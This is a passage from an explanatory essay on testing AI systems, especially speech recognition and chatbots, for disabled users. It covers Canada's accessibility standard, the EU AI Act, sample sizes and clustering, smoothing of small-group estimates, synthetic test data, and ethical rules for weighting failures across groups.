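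The standard gives a procedure for setting thresholds but does not set them. Clause 12.8.3 requires limits on unacceptable risk and harm, set together with national disability organisations and accessibility experts. It does not specify whether every employer has to do this separately, and separate consultations could overwhelm the disability organisations. The bank would also have to stop using the tool if it no longer met the accessibility or equity criteria, but without an agreed limit, the bank and its applicants could easily disagree about whether that had happened.

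### Flexible wording and the auditor's problem

The standard deliberately omits precise technical requirements. It accepts that compliance "is best supported by testable, technically precise specifications", but argues that disabled people's needs vary too much and AI changes too quickly for such specifications to work. It therefore concentrates on processes and intended outcomes. The standard is the framework for a series, and it promises more precise technical guidance to support it.

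They have a point, since a maximum word error rate that was ambitious in 2025 might soon be too lenient. But Accessibility Standards Canada also states that organisations can use the standard for conformity assessment, and auditors need something definite to check. Web auditors often disagree even about true-or-false criteria. A word like "comparable" leaves much more room for judgement, so two competent auditors could test the same tool and reach opposite verdicts.

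Other parts of the standard are easy to audit. An auditor can check whether the public registry exists, whether the bank paid its testers, and whether the contract lets the bank end the purchase if performance declines. User interfaces must meet EN 301 549, a European accessibility standard with detailed technical requirements. But a bank could pass all these checks with a tool that fails for people with severe dysarthria.

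Inconsistent wording also makes the auditor's job harder. Clause 11.1.3 requires separate results for disabled people, while clause 11.2.3 only recommends including them in accuracy assessments. The definition of an equivalent alternative includes equivalent timeliness, but clause 12.11, which obliges organisations to provide one, requires only "reasonable timeliness". The bank could avoid some disputes by agreeing on numerical limits with disability organisations and writing them into the contract before testing begins.

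### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 9*. The high-risk category includes many uses of AI in employment. The law does not set the thresholds, so a developer could choose lenient ones, but an auditor can at least check whether the system met them. Developers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups.

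The two documents differ most on data. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires data sets to be "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the groups the developer intends the system to be used on. The Canadian standard also calls for representative data, but does not accept it as sufficient for people who would remain outliers. The European rule on reporting is weaker too. *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include its performance for specific groups only "when appropriate".

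For accessibility, the AI Act relies on two existing directives. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act* explains that the directives' requirements apply only to high-risk systems that EU accessibility law already covers, such as some banking services and self-service terminals. An interview tool would not necessarily be covered.

Most of these provisions do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

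The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities has applied since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation. A tool would be unlikely to break the ban merely by transcribing disabled applicants' speech badly.

The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to test how AI systems perform for disabled people. A company cannot report separate results for disabled people without knowing who is disabled, and EU law restricts the use of health data. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The new regulation extends this permission to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. They may use the data only if no other data would work, and must delete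 it once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if its retention period ends.

### Evidence of adoption

There is little public evidence that anyone has adopted the Canadian standard. In *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Baker Botts expects the standard to influence procurement and suggests that federal bodies and many private buyers may make its requirements a condition of purchase, but it names none that have. Some organisations may be following parts of the standard without announcing it. One that followed all of it would be easier to identify, because it would have to publish its plans to use AI and keep a public registry of harms.

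The standard is voluntary but could become mandatory. Accessibility Standards Canada can recommend it to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act, the federal law on removing barriers for disabled people. It has also committed to start reviewing the standard by December 2029.

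## Whom to test and how many: sampling small groups

The Canadian standard requires separate results for disabled people but leaves each organisation to decide whom to test and how many people that takes. The evaluations so far found their test cases in very different ways:

| Evaluation | Source of the test cases | Cases it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Alsayegh and Masood's test of dysarthric speech | Eight speakers in a public collection | Dysarthria from causes other than cerebral palsy and ALS |
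| Mei and colleagues' aphasia audit | 321 speakers in a research collection | Recordings with unintelligible words |
| The Speech Accessibility Project's 2025 competition | Volunteers who recorded themselves at home | Most people with very unclear speech |
| OpenAI's tests on suicide and psychosis | Conversations that its models were likely to handle badly | Ordinary conversations |
| The study of ChatGPT health advice in four countries | 1,252 people who donated their chat histories for payment | People unwilling to share their histories |
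| Web accessibility audits | Pages that an auditor picked for variety, plus some random ones | Most rarely visited pages |

Most of these choices were sensible. Reusing a collection avoids having to find new speakers, and a random sample of conversations would contain hardly any about suicide. But estimating how often a system fails a group requires a probability sample, in which every member has a known chance of selection. Only the random pages in a web audit come close to that.

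### How many people a test needs

A random sample of 10,000 people would contain only about 17 with dysarthria. Suppose an evaluator asks each person to give a voice assistant one command and records whether it fails. To estimate a failure rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs this many independent observations:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For a failure rate of about 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, the required sample size is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0009, or about 384. A random sample would have to include about 226,000 people to contain 384 with dysarthria.

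The formula does not include the size of the group. If the assistant fails people with and without dysarthria about equally often, measuring both failure rates equally precisely takes the same number of testers from each group, even though the group without dysarthria is almost 600 times larger.

With 17 testers, the margin of error around a 10% failure rate would be 14 points, so the interval would run from an impossible −4% to 24%. The formula relies on an approximation that is inaccurate in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using that approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Exact methods are available for simple counts of failures.

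A system that passes every test in a small sample may still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails with probability *p*, it will pass all *n* independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/n, so after *n* tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With 17 testers, that is 18%, or 16% by exact calculation.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to safety tests of chatbots. A model that gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts could still give one as often as once in 174 prompts. If a paralysed man used a voice assistant to call his carer every night and it failed that often, about two calls a year would not go through.

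Comparing two products takes even more data. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% failure rate. That is more than three times the number of people who have recorded speech for the Speech Accessibility Project. Having the same people try both products can reduce the number of prompts needed, because differences between testers then affect the comparison less.

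### Many recordings from one speaker

Alsayegh and Masood's 732 utterances came from only eight people. If software fails on a speaker's first sentence, it will probably fail on the second too, because the voice is the same. A second sentence from the same speaker therefore adds less information than a sentence from someone new.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. Here it is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between speakers, as opposed to differences between one speaker's sentences. With *n* utterances in total and *m* from each speaker, the effective sample size is

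effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The eight speakers averaged 91.5 utterances each. If ρ, the correlation between results from the same speaker, is 0.3, the 732 utterances are equivalent to 732 ÷ (1 + 90.5 × 0.3), or about 26 independent ones. At a failure rate of 10%, the margin of error would be 12 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 732 independent utterances.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption. The effective sample size would be 73 with a value of 0.1 and 16 with a value of 0.5. A low value is unlikely for these recordings because error rates differed widely even among the four speakers with severe dysarthria.

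Recording the same eight people for longer would hardly help. With ρ at 0.3, even a million utterances from them would be worth fewer than 27 independent ones. To reach an effective sample size of 384, an evaluator would need:

| Utterances per speaker | Speakers | Total utterances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 384 |
| 5 | 169 | 845 |
| 10 | 142 | 1,421 |
| 100 | 118 | 11,789 |

Recording ten utterances per speaker instead of one cuts the number of speakers needed by almost two thirds. Increasing that to a hundred reduces the number by only another 24, to 118, and recruiting those 24 people would be easier than recording 90 more utterances from each of the other 118. Mei and colleagues' aphasia audit did well by this standard. Its 4,342 segments from 321 people with aphasia would be worth about 910 independent ones, again with ρ at 0.3.

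An evaluator can also correct the margin of error directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that widens it when items in the same cluster tend to succeed or fail together. *evalci* (2026), a software library, instead draws whole clusters at random, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. Both corrections need enough clusters, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models, cites about 50 as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time, and a study with eight speakers has even fewer clusters.

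Chatbot tests have the same problem when testers ask a model the same question several times. Kaur describes a test of Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Users receive individual responses, and readers cannot work out what share of the 1,640 were harmful. In nine safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests.

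### Oversampling and reweighting

An evaluator who needs hundreds of people from a small group has to oversample it. This distorts the overall average, but weights can correct the distortion if the evaluator knows each person's chance of selection.

In a hypothetical city of a million people, 1,700 have dysarthria. An evaluator picks 400 of them at random, along with 600 other residents. The assistant fails half of the testers with dysarthria and 5% of the others. The raw failure rate is 23%, which greatly overstates the rate for the whole city. Each tester with dysarthria represents 4.25 residents (1,700 ÷ 400), while each of the others represents about 1,664. Counting each result that many times gives an overall rate of 5.08%, and the evaluator also has a good estimate for people with dysarthria.

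Existing datasets sometimes oversample some groups by accident. Half of the eight speakers in the Strathclyde test have severe dysarthria, and AssemblyAI's average error rate across all eight speakers' utterances was about 27%. If half of all people with dysarthria had a mild form, a quarter a moderate form and a quarter a severe form (shares invented for illustration), the reweighted average would be about 18%. Reweighting OpenAI's 92% on difficult conversations about psychosis would require knowing how likely each conversation was to enter the test.

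How many people to take from each group depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, each group's share of the sample should be proportional to its share of the population multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, √(p × (1 − p)). To estimate every group's own rate equally well, the share should be proportional to p × (1 − p), and the group's share of the population drops out. For the same city and 1,000 testers, the results are:

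| Aim | Testers with dysarthria | Other testers | Margin, overall rate | Margin, dysarthria rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most precise overall rate | 4 | 996 | ±1.4 points | ±49 points |
| The most precise gap between the groups | 696 | 304 | ±2.4 points | ±3.7 points |
| Equally precise rates for both groups | 840 | 160 | ±3.4 points | ±3.4 points |

A company that cares only about its average would be right to test four people with dysarthria, but it would learn almost nothing about them. Testing 840 of them instead widens the overall margin of error by two points, which matters little unless the company needs a very precise average.

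### Borrowing data from other groups

Even with oversampling, some groups will have only a handful of testers. Government statisticians have a similar difficulty when they estimate incomes in small towns from a national survey. They use small-area estimation, which combines each town's own data with a prediction based on the other towns. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, adapt this method to AI. It works as follows:

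1. Take a random sample of cases from each group and have people grade them.
2. Find something that roughly predicts the grade and is available for every case, including the ungraded ones. An AI judge's score would do.
3. Adjust each group's average grade. If the sampled cases have higher judge scores than the group as a whole, they were probably easier than usual, so the estimate should come down. A regression determines how far to trust the judge.
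4. Use the data from all the groups to predict each group's average from its characteristics, such as its average judge score.
5. Combine the adjusted average from step 3 with the prediction from step 4.

The last step uses a weighted average:

final estimate = γ × adjusted average + (1 − γ) × prediction, where γ = σ² ÷ (σ² + d)

Here *d* is the sampling variance of the group's adjusted average, and σ² measures how much the groups' true averages vary around their predictions. If a group has plenty of data, *d* is small and γ is close to 1, so the estimate stays close to the group's own adjusted average. If it has little data, the estimate is close to the prediction.

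Kawano and colleagues tested the method on two datasets in which they already knew every grade. The first contained 9,324 answers by phi-4, a Microsoft model, to 34 types of question. They sampled 10% of the answers, about 27 per type. The plain averages had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Smoothing reduced this to 6.1. The predictor was the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. Letting related types of question share more information reduced the error to 5.9.

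The second set contained 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100. Across 63 groups, smoothing cut the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5. In the quarter of groups with the least precise averages, it narrowed the 95% interval from 15 points to 7. Users in those groups also tended to be the least satisfied, so smoothing most improved the estimates for the groups a developer had good reason to examine.

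A poor predictor can increase the error. When the researchers skipped the regression in step 3 and fully trusted a weak predictor, the error on the first set rose from 8.2 to about 10.6 points. Pooling the groups without any predictor barely improved on the plain averages.

Smoothing is most dangerous for a group that is unlike the others. Suppose an assistant fails 10 of 17 testers with severe dysarthria, a rate of 59% with a standard error of 12 points. The rate predicted from the other groups' data is 20%, and true rates typically differ from such predictions by 6 points. Then γ, the weight given to the group's own rate, is 36 ÷ (36 + 144), or 0.2, and the final estimate is 28%. If the true rate is 59%, that estimate is less than half of it. With 272 testers and the same observed rate, γ would be 0.8 and the estimate 51%.

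*SureMap* (2024) notes that pooled estimates vary less from sample to sample but are generally biased unless all the groups have the same average. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) warns that borrowing from incompatible sources can make estimates worse. The good results above do not rule this out, because they are averages over 34 and 63 groups, and a method can lower the average error while raising it for the most unusual group. Neither dataset divided people by disability. An evaluator who uses smoothing should therefore publish each group's unsmoothed result beside the smoothed one, and include severity among the predictors.

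### How far to split the results

A test has adequate power if it has a high chance, usually at least 80%, of detecting a difference large enough to matter. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, found that power quickly becomes inadequate even in a very large study. Adu Bonsu compared two models that predict which intensive-care patients will die in hospital, using 50,650 test patients, and looked for subgroups in which one model was much better.

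Adu Bonsu could calculate the size needed for adequate statistical power for 156 subgroups, and only 57 (37%) were large enough. Three quarters of the subgroups defined by one characteristic were large enough, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest vulnerability score, which combined the death rate with how much the models disagreed, but 581 patients were too few for a firm conclusion.

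Standard formulas also become unreliable in small groups. In simulated groups of 25 patients for whom the two models were equally good, the method still reported a difference 61% of the time. An evaluator with a few hundred disabled testers should therefore choose a few broad groups in advance and treat any finding in a narrower group as a reason to test more people.

Small samples are better at revealing a serious failure than at ruling one out. When an assistant fails 10 of 17 people, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 33% to 82%. Even 33% would be unacceptable for most purposes, so the developer doesn't need 384 testers to know that something is wrong.

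### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Picking out the worst result from a long list is riskier. Suppose an assistant fails 10% of people in each of 20 groups, and an evaluator tests 20 people from each. By chance, some groups will have one failure and others four or five. On average, the worst of the 20 groups will show a failure rate of about 24%, although the true rate is 10% in all of them. This overstatement grows as the evaluator tests fewer people per group or more groups.

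Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that common measures of inequality between groups have this upward bias, including the variance of the groups' scores and the largest distance from the average. For the variance, they could calculate how large the bias is:

expected variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + average sampling variance

In the example, the true scores do not vary, but the observed failure rates would still have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. Subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance corrects for this. Estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data adds more noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract that too. On a widely used income dataset, the usual measures indicated significant differences between groups, but these were no longer significant after the correction.

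The correction estimates how unequal the groups are overall, but it cannot identify which group the system serves worst. To find out, the evaluator has to test new people from the group that looked worst. If its rate falls from 24% to about 10% in the second test, the first result was mostly bad luck. Dropping small groups from the analysis would also remove the noise, but Lum and colleagues point out that this could further marginalise people whom developers already neglect.

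### Searching for groups nobody has named

So far the evaluator has had to name the groups beforehand, but software can also search for groups in which a model does badly. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tried this in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), with a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They combined the model's predictions with image features from a second, non-medical model, then used an algorithm to sort 22,281 test images into 15 clusters of similar cases. They then used the patients' records to work out what the images in each cluster had in common.

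The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray. Sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected, ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters and from 39% to 60% across the recorded groups. The angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices explained the clusters better than patients' sex or race did.

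Part of the wider range comes from the method. Because the algorithm used the model's predictions, it could group images that the model nearly always labelled as enlarged hearts. In the worst cluster, which was of this kind, sensitivity was 98%, but the model correctly cleared only 2% of the normal hearts. This is a real fault, though a doctor who doesn't know the model's prediction could not tell which patients belong to the cluster.

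The researchers could not explain every cluster. Two had similar descriptions but differed by 24 points in sensitivity, so something missing from the records must have separated them. An algorithm will also divide even uniform data into clusters, and Bi and colleagues warn that testing for differences on the same data that produced the clusters leads to false findings. Finding the clusters in one half of the data and testing them in the other reduces this risk, but a rare group may then have too few members in either half.

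For speech recognition, a search like this might find recordings with long pauses or a hoarse voice without anyone labelling them. It would not find the paralysed man who calls his carer at night, because his recordings sound like everybody else's. It also cannot find people who are missing from the test data.

### When equal or unequal scores mislead

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal scores are an unreliable sign of fairness, even when the data represent every group well, because groups can differ in how hard their cases are to predict.

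Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital. In one town, every patient's risk is either 5% or 95%, so the best possible predictions are right 95% of the time. In another, every patient's risk is either 40% or 60%, so the best possible predictions are right only 60% of the time. Equalising the two scores would require making the model less accurate for the first town.

A system can also score equally well for two groups but serve one of them worse, if the groups were tested in different conditions. For example, a speech recogniser might get 9% of words wrong both for people who stutter and for everyone else. The people who stutter all recorded themselves in a quiet clinic. The others recorded 80% of their speech in quiet rooms, where the recogniser got 5% of words wrong, and 20% in the street, where it got 25% wrong. In a quiet room, the recogniser therefore makes almost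 twice as many errors for people who stutter (9% against 5%).

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a controlled comparison alongside the ordinary one. The evaluator reweights the whole test population to resemble the group in some respect, such as background noise, and compares the two scores. If the gap disappears, the difference in noise explains it. The gap still matters, because people who can only use a product in noisy places have to live with its mistakes. Choosing what to control for takes some knowledge of what causes the gap. In Mei and colleagues' audit, for example, matching speakers on recording length removed some of the effect of aphasia.

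No comparison is reliable if the outcome being measured affected who is in the data. Suppose 100 people with dysarthria try a voice assistant. It gets 10% of words wrong for 60 of them and 60% wrong for the other 40. Thirty of those 40 stop using it. An evaluator who later tests the remaining 70 users will find an average error rate of 17%, although the average for all 100 was 30%.

Collecting more data in the same way does not remove sampling bias. Kawano and colleagues showed this by making chatbot responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then analysing the sample as if it were random. As the sample grew, the bias stayed about the same but the margin of error shrank, so their 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Pfohl and colleagues add that evaluators cannot detect such a bias from the data alone, so they have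 to find out how people came to be in the sample, for example by contacting those who stopped using the product.

### Recruitment, payment and privacy

Letting people record themselves at home has brought the Speech Accessibility Project far more speakers than earlier collections had. But remote volunteers need a device, the confidence to use it and enough energy to record, which may be one reason the project's speakers have mostly had mild impairments. The project balanced the recordings by diagnosis for its second competition, but this corrects only part of the skew because people with the same diagnosis differ so much.

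Recruiting people from a narrow source can bias a collection in ways that its label does not reveal. *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark of clinical speech, includes a collection of stuttered speech from speakers who had all had therapy to make their speech more fluent. A speech recogniser could do well on this collection and still fail people who stutter and have never had therapy.

The Canadian standard requires organisations to pay disabled testers, for good reasons. Testing is work, and it takes longer for someone who speaks slowly. Payment might also bring in people who could not otherwise spare the time. But it may attract the same experienced testers repeatedly, and in some countries extra income can reduce a person's disability benefits. None of the studies in the table at the start compared paid with unpaid testers, so it is not clear how much payment changes who takes part.

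Many people would rather not disclose a disability, which makes testing by group harder. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States. The race or ethnicity of the people in the data was reported for fewer than 4% of the devices, and age groups for fewer than 19%. They name privacy as one obstacle to collecting this information.

A company could guess who has a disability instead of asking, but the guesses can distort the result. According to *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), the distortion depends on whether errors in the guesses are related to the outcome the evaluator is measuring. If a company assumed that customers had dysarthria whenever its speech recogniser reported low confidence, it would pick out people whose speech the software recognised poorly. It would miss those with dysarthria whose speech the software recognised well, and so overstate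 the group's error rate. Asking volunteers is more accurate and lets them give informed consent.

### Synthetic speakers and respondents

Artificial test data would avoid much of the cost of recruitment and the risk to privacy. *AphaVoice* (2026) describes a model that generates speech with the repetitions, false starts and wrong sounds of aphasia. Its developers wanted speech recognition to get about 38% of the words wrong, the average they took from earlier research on real speakers, and the result was close. Most of the errors were missing or substituted words, which is plausible for aphasia. Only about a fifth were added words, which noise in the synthetic audio would tend to cause.

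However, matching an average error rate is weak evidence that synthetic voices are realistic. Mei and colleagues found error rates of 12% to 17% for real speakers with aphasia, so the right target depends on the speakers, the software and how testers clean the text. A synthetic voice could also reach the target by repeating the same few mistakes, while real speakers differ greatly from one another.

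Synthetic speech is easier to justify for training a recogniser than for testing one. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) describes a careful check of whether it helps in training. The researchers left one real speaker with dysarthria out of the training of both the voice generator and the recogniser, tested the recogniser on that person, and repeated this for each of the eight speakers. If the synthetic voices were unrealistic, the recogniser would do badly on the real person. A test using only synthetic speech would not reveal this problem. A generator trained on seven people can produce any number of recordings, but it can't be relied on to reproduce the speech of people unlike those seven.

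Researchers also use language models to imitate survey respondents. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which these simulated respondents reproduced average answers to American election surveys well. Simulated respondents are cheap and quick, which makes them useful for testing a question's wording before asking real people. But the models consistently give too few extreme answers, so a synthetic group can have the right average and far too little variety. An evaluator looking for the few people a product fails badly would miss those cases.

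Kutzner and colleagues want researchers to check synthetic respondents against real people separately for each subgroup, and to compare the synthetic respondents' predictions with what people actually do. For a group that is hard to recruit, this check requires recruiting the people the synthetic respondents were supposed to replace.

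## How much each failure should count: weighting

Even with a reliable failure rate for every group, a buyer may find that one product is better for most users and another is better for a few. Suppose a city is choosing between two voice assistants for 100,000 residents. Of these, 99,000 are ordinary users, who can pick up a phone when the assistant mishears them. The other 1,000 (1%) are high-stakes users, who cannot use a phone or keyboard and rely on the assistant to call for help. System A fails 4% of the ordinary users and 40% of the high-stakes users. System B fails 4.5% and 15%. If everyone makes one request, the failures are:

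| | Ordinary users | High-stakes users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3,960 | 400 | 4,360 |
| System B | 4,455 | 150 | 4,605 |

Choosing B would spare 250 high-stakes users a failure and cause 495 more failures among ordinary users. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how the city combines the two groups' results:

| Rule | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all users | 4.36% | 4.605% | A |
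| Average of the two groups' rates | 22% | 9.75% | B |
| Harm per 100 users, if a high-stakes failure counts ten times | 7.96 | 5.96 | B |
| Failure rate of the worst-served group | 40% | 15% | B |
| Average failure rate of the worst-served 10% of users | 7.6% | 5.55% | B |
| Floor: no group may have a failure rate above 10% | Fails | Fails | Neither |

### Counting people equally or groups equally

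The population average weights each group by its share of users, which has the merit of counting every person once. But its main assumption, that all failures are equally bad, is false in this city, where a failure delays one person by a few seconds and leaves another without help. If the assumption were true, choosing B would let down 245 more residents for no good reason.

Equal group weights ignore the groups' sizes:

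equal-weight average = sum of the groups' failure rates ÷ number of groups

Weighting every group equally makes sense when group sizes depend only on who happened to volunteer for the test, but it can still hide a loss for the people a system serves worst. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested Dutch speech recognition on five groups: native children, teenagers and older adults, and non-native teenagers and adults. When they added sped-up and slowed-down recordings to the training data, the equal-weight average error rate on read speech fell from 40.0% to 38.6%. Native children gained most, with their error rate falling from 41.6% to 35.1%. The error rate for non-native adults, already the highest, rose from 57.2% to 58.5%.

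Under equal weighting, how much a failure counts also depends on how the evaluator divides users into groups. With two groups, each high-stakes failure in the city counts 99 times as much as an ordinary one. If the evaluator split the ordinary users into nine equal age bands, each high-stakes failure would count only 11 times as much, even though nobody's circumstances had changed.

### Severity weights and the break-even point

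A more direct approach is to decide how bad each failure is. A severity weight says how much one failure counts relative to another, and the score becomes an estimate of expected harm:

expected harm = sum over groups of (group share × group failure rate × severity weight)

If an ordinary failure has a weight of 1, the two systems are equally good when the weight of a high-stakes failure is

break-even weight = extra ordinary failures ÷ high-stakes failures prevented = 495 ÷ 250 = 1.98

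Above that weight B is better, and below it A is. The argument for a weight above 1, and perhaps for going further, has six steps:

1. A score that guides a choice should reflect how much harm failures do, as well as how many there are.
2. The same failure does more harm to a high-stakes user than to an ordinary one.
3. A high-stakes failure should therefore count for more.
4. A harm of a given size matters more if the person who suffers it is already worse off.
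5. Many high-stakes users are worse off than most people.
6. Many of their failures should therefore count for even more than the size of the harm alone would justify.

The first three steps are hard to reject for someone choosing a product. The city needs weights, although an engineer who only wants to know whether a new version makes fewer mistakes does not.

The city only has to decide whether a missed call for help is at least twice as bad as a misheard song request, which few people would find difficult. Nobody can prove that it is 50 times as bad, rather than 40 or 60 times, so the usual objection is that any particular weight is arbitrary, but the decision doesn't require that much precision. Refusing to choose a weight doesn't avoid the objection, because the population average gives every failure a weight of 1, which is much harder to defend.

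Measurement can also replace some of the guesswork. If a failure typically delays an ordinary user by 20 seconds and leaves a high-stakes user waiting 20 minutes for help, the weight based on time alone would be 60. The measurement has to come from actual use of the product, because the same error can do very different kinds of harm. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of facial recognition. When the police use it to find wanted people in a crowd, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. When a government uses it to monitor people on visas, a missed match is more dangerous, because it can make someone who followed the rules look as if they had not.

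The objection is stronger when the high-stakes group is very small. If only 100 of the city's 100,000 residents were high-stakes users, the break-even weight would be about 20, and reasonable people might disagree about whether the harm is that much greater. Uncertain test results also make the break-even weight uncertain. With 100 high-stakes testers per system, the weight in the original example could lie between about 1.3 and 3.8, even if the rates for ordinary users were exactly right.

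### Extra weight for people who are worse off

The philosopher Derek Parfit gives the best-known defence of step 4 in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). He starts with Thomas Nagel's example of a family with one healthy child and one who has a painful disability. The parents can move to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city where the other child could get special treatment. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel still thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, though other considerations might outweigh this.

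Parfit turns this thought into a general principle, the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." A utilitarian would also help badly off people first in many cases, but only because it is often easier to do them a lot of good. On the Priority View, helping them matters more even when they gain less. Mathematically, the value of an outcome is

total value = sum over people of v(well-being)

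where v rises with well-being, but more and more slowly.

The principle does not specify how slowly v rises. Suppose ordinary users have a well-being of 80, high-stakes users have a well-being of 40, and a failure lowers anyone's well-being by one point. If v is the logarithm, the lost point counts about 2.01 times as much for a high-stakes user, which is just enough to favour B. If v is the square root, it counts about 1.42 times as much, and A is still better. Parfit concedes that the view gives no exact weights and that people must use their judgement.

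Adding a priority weight to a severity weight counts the same thing twice if an evaluator raises both because somebody is poor. Parfit avoids this by assuming that each point is an equal benefit to whoever gets it, so the priority weight applies only after the size of the harm is settled. The two weights then multiply. A severity weight of 1.5 would not be enough to favour B, and neither would a priority weight of 1.5, but their product, 2.25, would be.

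Step 5, the claim that many high-stakes users are worse off, is empirical and has exceptions. Parfit points out that a disabled person may need a wheelchair more urgently than an able-bodied person needs anything, and still have the better life on the whole. He gives priority to people who are worse off, not to urgent needs. A rich paralysed man might therefore get no priority weight, although a missed call to his carer would still have a high severity weight. In most practical cases, the disagreement between utilitarians and Parfit will matter less than it seems, because severity alone raises the weight well above the break-even point.

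### The worst-served group first

Some rules drop the other groups from the calculation altogether. The worst-group score is the highest failure rate of any group:

worst-group score = maximum over groups of the group failure rate

People often trace this idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities in a society are unjust unless they benefit its worst-off members. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it, and thought they would protect themselves against the worst place. The economist John Harsanyi replied that they would weigh each risk by its probability. A resident with a 1% chance of being a high-stakes user would then compare expected harms, which gives the same break-even weight of 1.98. Rawls was also writing about the basic institutions of a society, and the group with the highest failure rate is not necessarily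 the worst off in life.

A more practical defence is that a product's users may change. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) points out that, of all possible mixtures of the groups, the one with the worst average consists entirely of the worst-served group. System B's average failure rate therefore cannot exceed 15%, whatever the mix of these two groups. System A's average is 4.36% in the city but would approach 40% in a rehabilitation clinic. The limit on System B's failure rate matters to anyone who sells a product without knowing who will use it.

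Developers can build the same rule into training, by adjusting a model to reduce the largest of the groups' average errors:

minimise over models [maximum over groups of (average training error in the group)]

This method has two known weaknesses. A large network can do well on the worst group's training examples and still fail on new people from that group, so the method needs strong safeguards against memorisation. It also goes wrong when one group's labels are unreliable, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns, because the model may learn the mistakes in the labels. Even people find disordered speech hard to transcribe, so this is a serious risk for speech recognition.

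The worst-group rule also lets a tiny group determine which system ranks higher. Suppose a system C fails 16% of users in both groups. Its worst-group score is 16%, so it ranks above A, which scores 40%. Replacing A with C would prevent failures for 240 high-stakes users and cause 11,880 more failures among ordinary users, almost 50 for each one prevented. That might be right if each prevented failure saved a life, but C would still rank higher if each one saved only a few minutes. C also ranks higher under equal group weights, with an average failure rate of 16% compared with 22% for A.

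Worst-group scores are also noisy, since the worst of many small groups usually looks worse than it is. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), which studies how making a speech model smaller by removing parts of it affects different groups, sensibly chose the worst-group error rate as its main measure before the analysis and analysed only groups with at least 200 recordings and 30 minutes of speech. But 200 recordings from a handful of speakers still reveal little about a group. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examines Fair-Speech, a collection that Meta made for comparing groups of American speakers. Speakers aged 31 to 45 had a higher error rate than every other age group, which is unlikely to be an effect of age and probably reflects which speakers happened to be in the collection.

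### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, which banks use to estimate the average loss on their worst days, is a compromise between the worst-group score and the population average. Applied to users, it ranks them by failure rate and averages over the worst-served share:

conditional value at risk = average failure rate of the worst-served t% of users

If everyone within a group has the same failure rate, the results for the city are:

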